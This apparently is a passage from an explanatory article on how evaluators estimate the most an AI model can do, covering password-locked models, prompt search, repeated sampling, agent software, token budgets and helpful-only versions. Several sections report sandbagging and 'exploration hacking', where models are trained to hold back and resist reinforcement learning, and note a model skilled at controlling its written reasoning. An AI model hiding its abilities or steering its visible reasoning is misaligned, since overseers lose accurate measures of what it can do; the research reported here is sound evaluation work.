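Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a similar check of 800 transcripts. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, and monitoring of the model's use inside the company also found no cases. If the 800 are a fair sample, this result gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.4 percent of such transcripts contain sandbagging the grader could recognise.

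Cedar's transcripts in the auditing game also looked innocent, which is some reason for caution about that last condition. But Cedar had learned its behaviour directly and didn't need to reason about it, whereas a current model that decided to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning, as the June model did. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

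A disappointing answer may also come from a different model, which no wording of the prompt can fix. Claude Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which screen requests about hacking, biology and some kinds of AI development. When a request triggered a safeguard in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators using the coding app Claude Code had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. Those who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal, and could count the task as a failure or send it to Opus 4.8, but neither choice measures what Fable 5 could have done.

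### Are artificial locks too easy to open?

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back for its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models may have learned a simple rule about the password, while natural underperformance could depend on the situation in much more complicated ways. They also trained each model to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

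A small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues suggests that a lock is harder to remove when a model learns it together with the task. They taught tiny networks to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. Some networks learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together. The networks that learned both together needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number of examples was still small and every network unlocked eventually.

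Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable, because the model produces its own training examples. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt strengthens or weakens the behaviour behind it according to

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With groups of eight, a model that deliberately solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts will fail every attempt in more than 99 percent of groups.

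In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to avoid successful actions in this way on biology and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning while still performing normally on related tasks. In the earlier coding result, by contrast, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability from models that had only learned to imitate a weaker one. Jang and colleagues also tested leading models without this training. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about how they were being trained, and did so more often when they had discovered it themselves, but they showed little tendency to act on such plans.

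Fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities in the resistant models too. It is the best available remedy, because it has now worked both where prompting failed and where reinforcement learning failed. But Greenblatt and colleagues warn that good examples may not exist if a model's hidden ability exceeds what any person can demonstrate. Evaluators would then have to use examples from weaker solvers, and training on such examples left the password-locked models well short of what they could do.

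## How do evaluators estimate the most a model can do?

Evaluators try several elicitation methods and keep the highest score. This gives a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a method that works better. For a single model, measured gaps between methods range from undetectable to about 45 percentage points. The large gaps mostly come from letting the model reason, use better agent software or try more than once, while encouraging words add little.

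### Why a failure proves so little

A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can. If a model fails, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have used a confusing prompt, left out a tool or stopped the run too early. Evaluators can try only some of the permitted methods, so their best result is a lower bound on the most the model can do.

Luck can make an estimate too low or too high. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent per attempt, at 95 percent confidence. If an evaluator tests sixty prompts, each on its own set of 100 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60 percent, the best score will typically be about 71 percent. The highest score is a safe lower bound on what the model can do only if the evaluator picks the method on one set of questions and measures it on another.

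### Better wording and automatic search

The easiest method is to rewrite the prompt. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested 60 combinations of "positive thinking" lines, such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!", on school mathematics problems. They tried each combination on three open models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

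Reasoning made by far the largest difference. Without any encouraging lines, it raised Llama 2 70B's score on 100 problems from 18 to 63 percent. With encouragement added, scores ranged from 62 to 70 percent and averaged 66. Current models often reason without being asked, and their effort settings control how much.

Battle and Gollapudi also let each model search for its own prompt, using a program that scores candidate prompts on practice problems. The resulting prompts were odd. One from Llama 2 70B addressed the model as a starship's commander, asked it to "plot a course through this turbulence", and started its answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning on the 100 practice problems used for the search and on 100 others used for evaluation.

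| Model | No added lines, evaluation | Chosen positive-thinking prompt, practice / evaluation | Optimised prompt, practice / evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 23 / 43 | 43 / 39 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47 | 25 / 47 | 40 / 46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63 | 39 / 70 | 61 / 60 |

Battle and Gollapudi favour the optimised prompts because the model's scores with them are higher on average over both sets and vary less between sets. But that average includes the practice problems, which the program had used to tune the prompts. On the evaluation problems, the model did about as well with no added lines, and chance alone could move these scores by several points. With the Star Trek prompt, which came from a smaller search, the model got 66 percent of the 50 practice problems right and 52 percent of 50 others. With no added lines, it got 60 percent of those others right.

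The positive-thinking prompts did much worse on the practice problems, perhaps because those problems were harder. If so, the search found prompts that helped with those problems but not with others. The study is good evidence that a search can find prompts no person would write, but weak evidence that these prompts improve a model's best performance.

Newer prompt optimisers, such as GEPA, have a model read the records of failed attempts and revise the prompt to prevent the same mistakes. The revised prompt can contain information, such as a warning that a certain tool rounds its results, so it may teach the model something for the length of a task, whereas "You are highly intelligent" can only bring out abilities the model already has.

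### One try or ten?

Suppose a model solves a task in 20 percent of single tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The model's best is 20 or 89 percent, depending on whether the user can pick out a correct answer. A programmer with a reliable test suite can run the model up to ten times, stopping when a script passes. This takes about 4.5 tries on average and produces a working script 89 percent of the time. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked can do the same, so a safety evaluator should use the higher figure. Someone who asks for medical advice and can't tell good answers from bad ones gets a good one 20 percent of the time, however many answers the model writes, unless voting or some other method helps choose among them.

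The 89 percent also requires that the model has a 20 percent chance on that particular task. An average of 20 percent over a whole test can arise in several ways:

| Chance of success per try | Average for one try | Share of tasks solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 89% |
| 40% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 20% |

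An evaluator therefore has to repeat the individual tasks and can't calculate the result of ten tries from the average.

Mistakes by the checker set another limit. Suppose a model is right on 20 percent of tries, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones. Then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or 71 percent, of the accepted answers are right. Taking the first accepted answer in ten tries gives a right one 69 percent of the time, and more tries cannot raise this above 71 percent. Real checkers can be worse. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

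Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so it reveals abilities the model already has without teaching it anything. But the checker that selects among the samples also contributes knowledge, and with unlimited samples the result could depend almost entirely on the checker.

### Agent software and larger budgets

Agent software lets a model act in many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three designs for this software on tasks that require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it starts to act.

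On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by up to 28 percentage points depending on the software, and ReAct did worst. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Opus gained more from the structured designs than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their software.

The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct agent also used a different web tool from the other two, so the designs may not explain the whole gap. Starace turned reasoning off for every model, which probably made a separate planning step more valuable than usual.

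METR (2026) found no such effect when it compared its own general-purpose agent software with products that developers had tuned for their models. It measured each model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's ReAct agent in 50.7 percent of resamples of the data. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's software in 14.5 percent of resamples, so Codex may have been slightly worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

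Software designed for conversation may hurt a model's performance on a test that has no user. With Codex, for example, GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering to do more work, although nobody was there to reply. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that software designed for a particular benchmark can outperform one general-purpose design in which the model takes every action by writing Python.

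A tool can also supply something the model lacks. If an agent looks up a chemical's boiling point, its success doesn't show that the model knew the boiling point. The score then measures the model and its tools together, which matters for predicting what users or attackers could do.

Agents also need enough tokens to finish. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. An evaluator with a smaller budget would have recorded all of these as failures. AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

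success rate = a + b × log(tokens per attempt)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points, multiplying the budget by ten adds about 17, and gaining 30 points takes 64 times the budget. The formula must fail eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, but it explains why evaluators can run out of money before they reach a model's limit.

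Older models levelled off much sooner. In METR's 2024 tests, agents built on GPT-4 had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens. The Decoder reports that newer models benefited disproportionately from larger token budgets in an AISI study of seven benchmarks. But when METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, from 8 to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed.

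### Does further training reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning is usually the most expensive method and the hardest to interpret. A single example was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, but training on thousands could teach a model a lot that it didn't already know. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that a few samples can change a model substantially, but objects to calling the effect of post-training "superficial". For example, reinforcement learning on math problems can lead a model that has had no post-training to write out full chains of reasoning.

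One way to tell whether a model already had an ability or has just learned it is to see how fast performance rises and how far the improvement spreads. If performance jumps after a handful of examples, including on tasks unlike them, that suggests the ability was already there. Slow improvement confined to the practised task looks more like learning. Many cases will fall in between.

METR (2024) measured how much post-training can improve a model's performance. It gave versions of GPT-4 the same simple agent software and 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering research questions. The version without post-training succeeded 5 percent of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded 30 percent of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. These additions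 raised the success rate only to 38 percent, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the first jump may reflect METR's lack of practice with the version without post-training, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for it. But the comparison suggests that evaluators can badly underestimate a model before post-training, and that further gains are harder to find afterwards. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

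### Better elicitation compared with new models

In METR's experiment, OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's work as showing that differences in elicitation are "much larger" than differences between model versions. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the developer's own training mattered as much as a new generation of model, while outside improvements to a finished model mattered much less.

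The gains from better elicitation vary. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with limited elicitation and 62.2 percent with better elicitation. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, new models made a larger difference than bigger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI reports that a tenfold increase in the token budget improved results by at most 59 percent, but an attacker can buy more tokens immediately and without any special skill.

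Models are improving so fast that even a well-elicited estimate of the most they can do is soon out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. At that rate, a new elicitation method that doubled a model's horizon would equal about 3.6 months of progress.

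METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds, according to Starace. For the original measurements, it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the software for two models, and less on the rest. Some differences between models could therefore reflect how much tuning each one received.

A test can also fail to show a model's limit because it is too easy. The longest hacking task in one AISI set would take a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time, even when restricted to 2.5 million tokens, so better elicitation could hardly have raised their scores. Evaluators would need longer tasks to measure how much more these models can do.

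### Models trained without refusals

A released model may refuse to answer questions about making weapons, and a test that counts refusals as failures will underestimate what the model can do. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) says that this version should be at least as capable as the released model on harmless questions, where neither refuses.

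Meeting that standard can take extra work, because developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. There may then be no earlier version without refusals, and they have to make one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released model could answer 75 percent of a set of hazardous questions but refuses 40 percent of them at random. It will score 45 percent. If the training that removes its refusals also lowers its ability by 5 points, the helpful-only version will score 70 percent. Both scores understate the released model's true ability of 75 percent. An evaluator can look for this loss of ability by comparing the two versions on harmless questions of similar difficulty, where the helpful-only version will score slightly lower.

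Attempts to remove refusals can also succeed only partly. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but the model still refused requests. The version of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained not to refuse occasionally considered refusing or holding back. A helpful-only score is therefore another lower bound on what a model can do, though usually a better one for dangerous abilities.

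Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' practices in early 2025. They found that OpenAI's report on o1 compared versions with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version for hazardous knowledge but didn't say how often it refused, and Google reported only on the released Gemini 1.5. Outside evaluators mostly had access to released models. They may also depend on developers for information about elicitation. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says its assessment rests partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's expected capabilities and how the company had elicited them.

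### What published studies leave out

Readers can judge a ceiling estimate only if they know how the evaluators obtained it. The *Frontier Lag* audit, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, examined how often academic papers report this. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. A language model extracted the details from the papers' abstracts, and also from the full text of the roughly one quarter that had a readable copy available.

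| Detail | Share of full texts that state it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

Only 36 of 3,052 papers stated every setting that applied. Reporting is improving, but only 3 percent of papers from 2026 did so. Abstracts report even less. Of those about models that can reason, 2.2 percent state whether reasoning was on. About half of all the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, so a reader who sees "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" often can't tell whether the researchers tested a strong model with tools or a weak one that had to answer immediately.

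The audit also found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't give a test date, so the audit usually assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The work in those papers may be more careful than most, so the typical gap could be larger.

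Small omissions can add up. If nine features of a test each lower a model's performance by 10 percent, and the losses multiply, 39 percent remains (0.9⁹). *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with SWE-bench Verified, where nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8 percent to 9.9 percent. This example is much weaker evidence than the survey of reporting, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model. It therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from poor elicitation. The audit also didn't rerun any of the experiments, and nobody knows how many of the reported failures would disappear with better elicitation.
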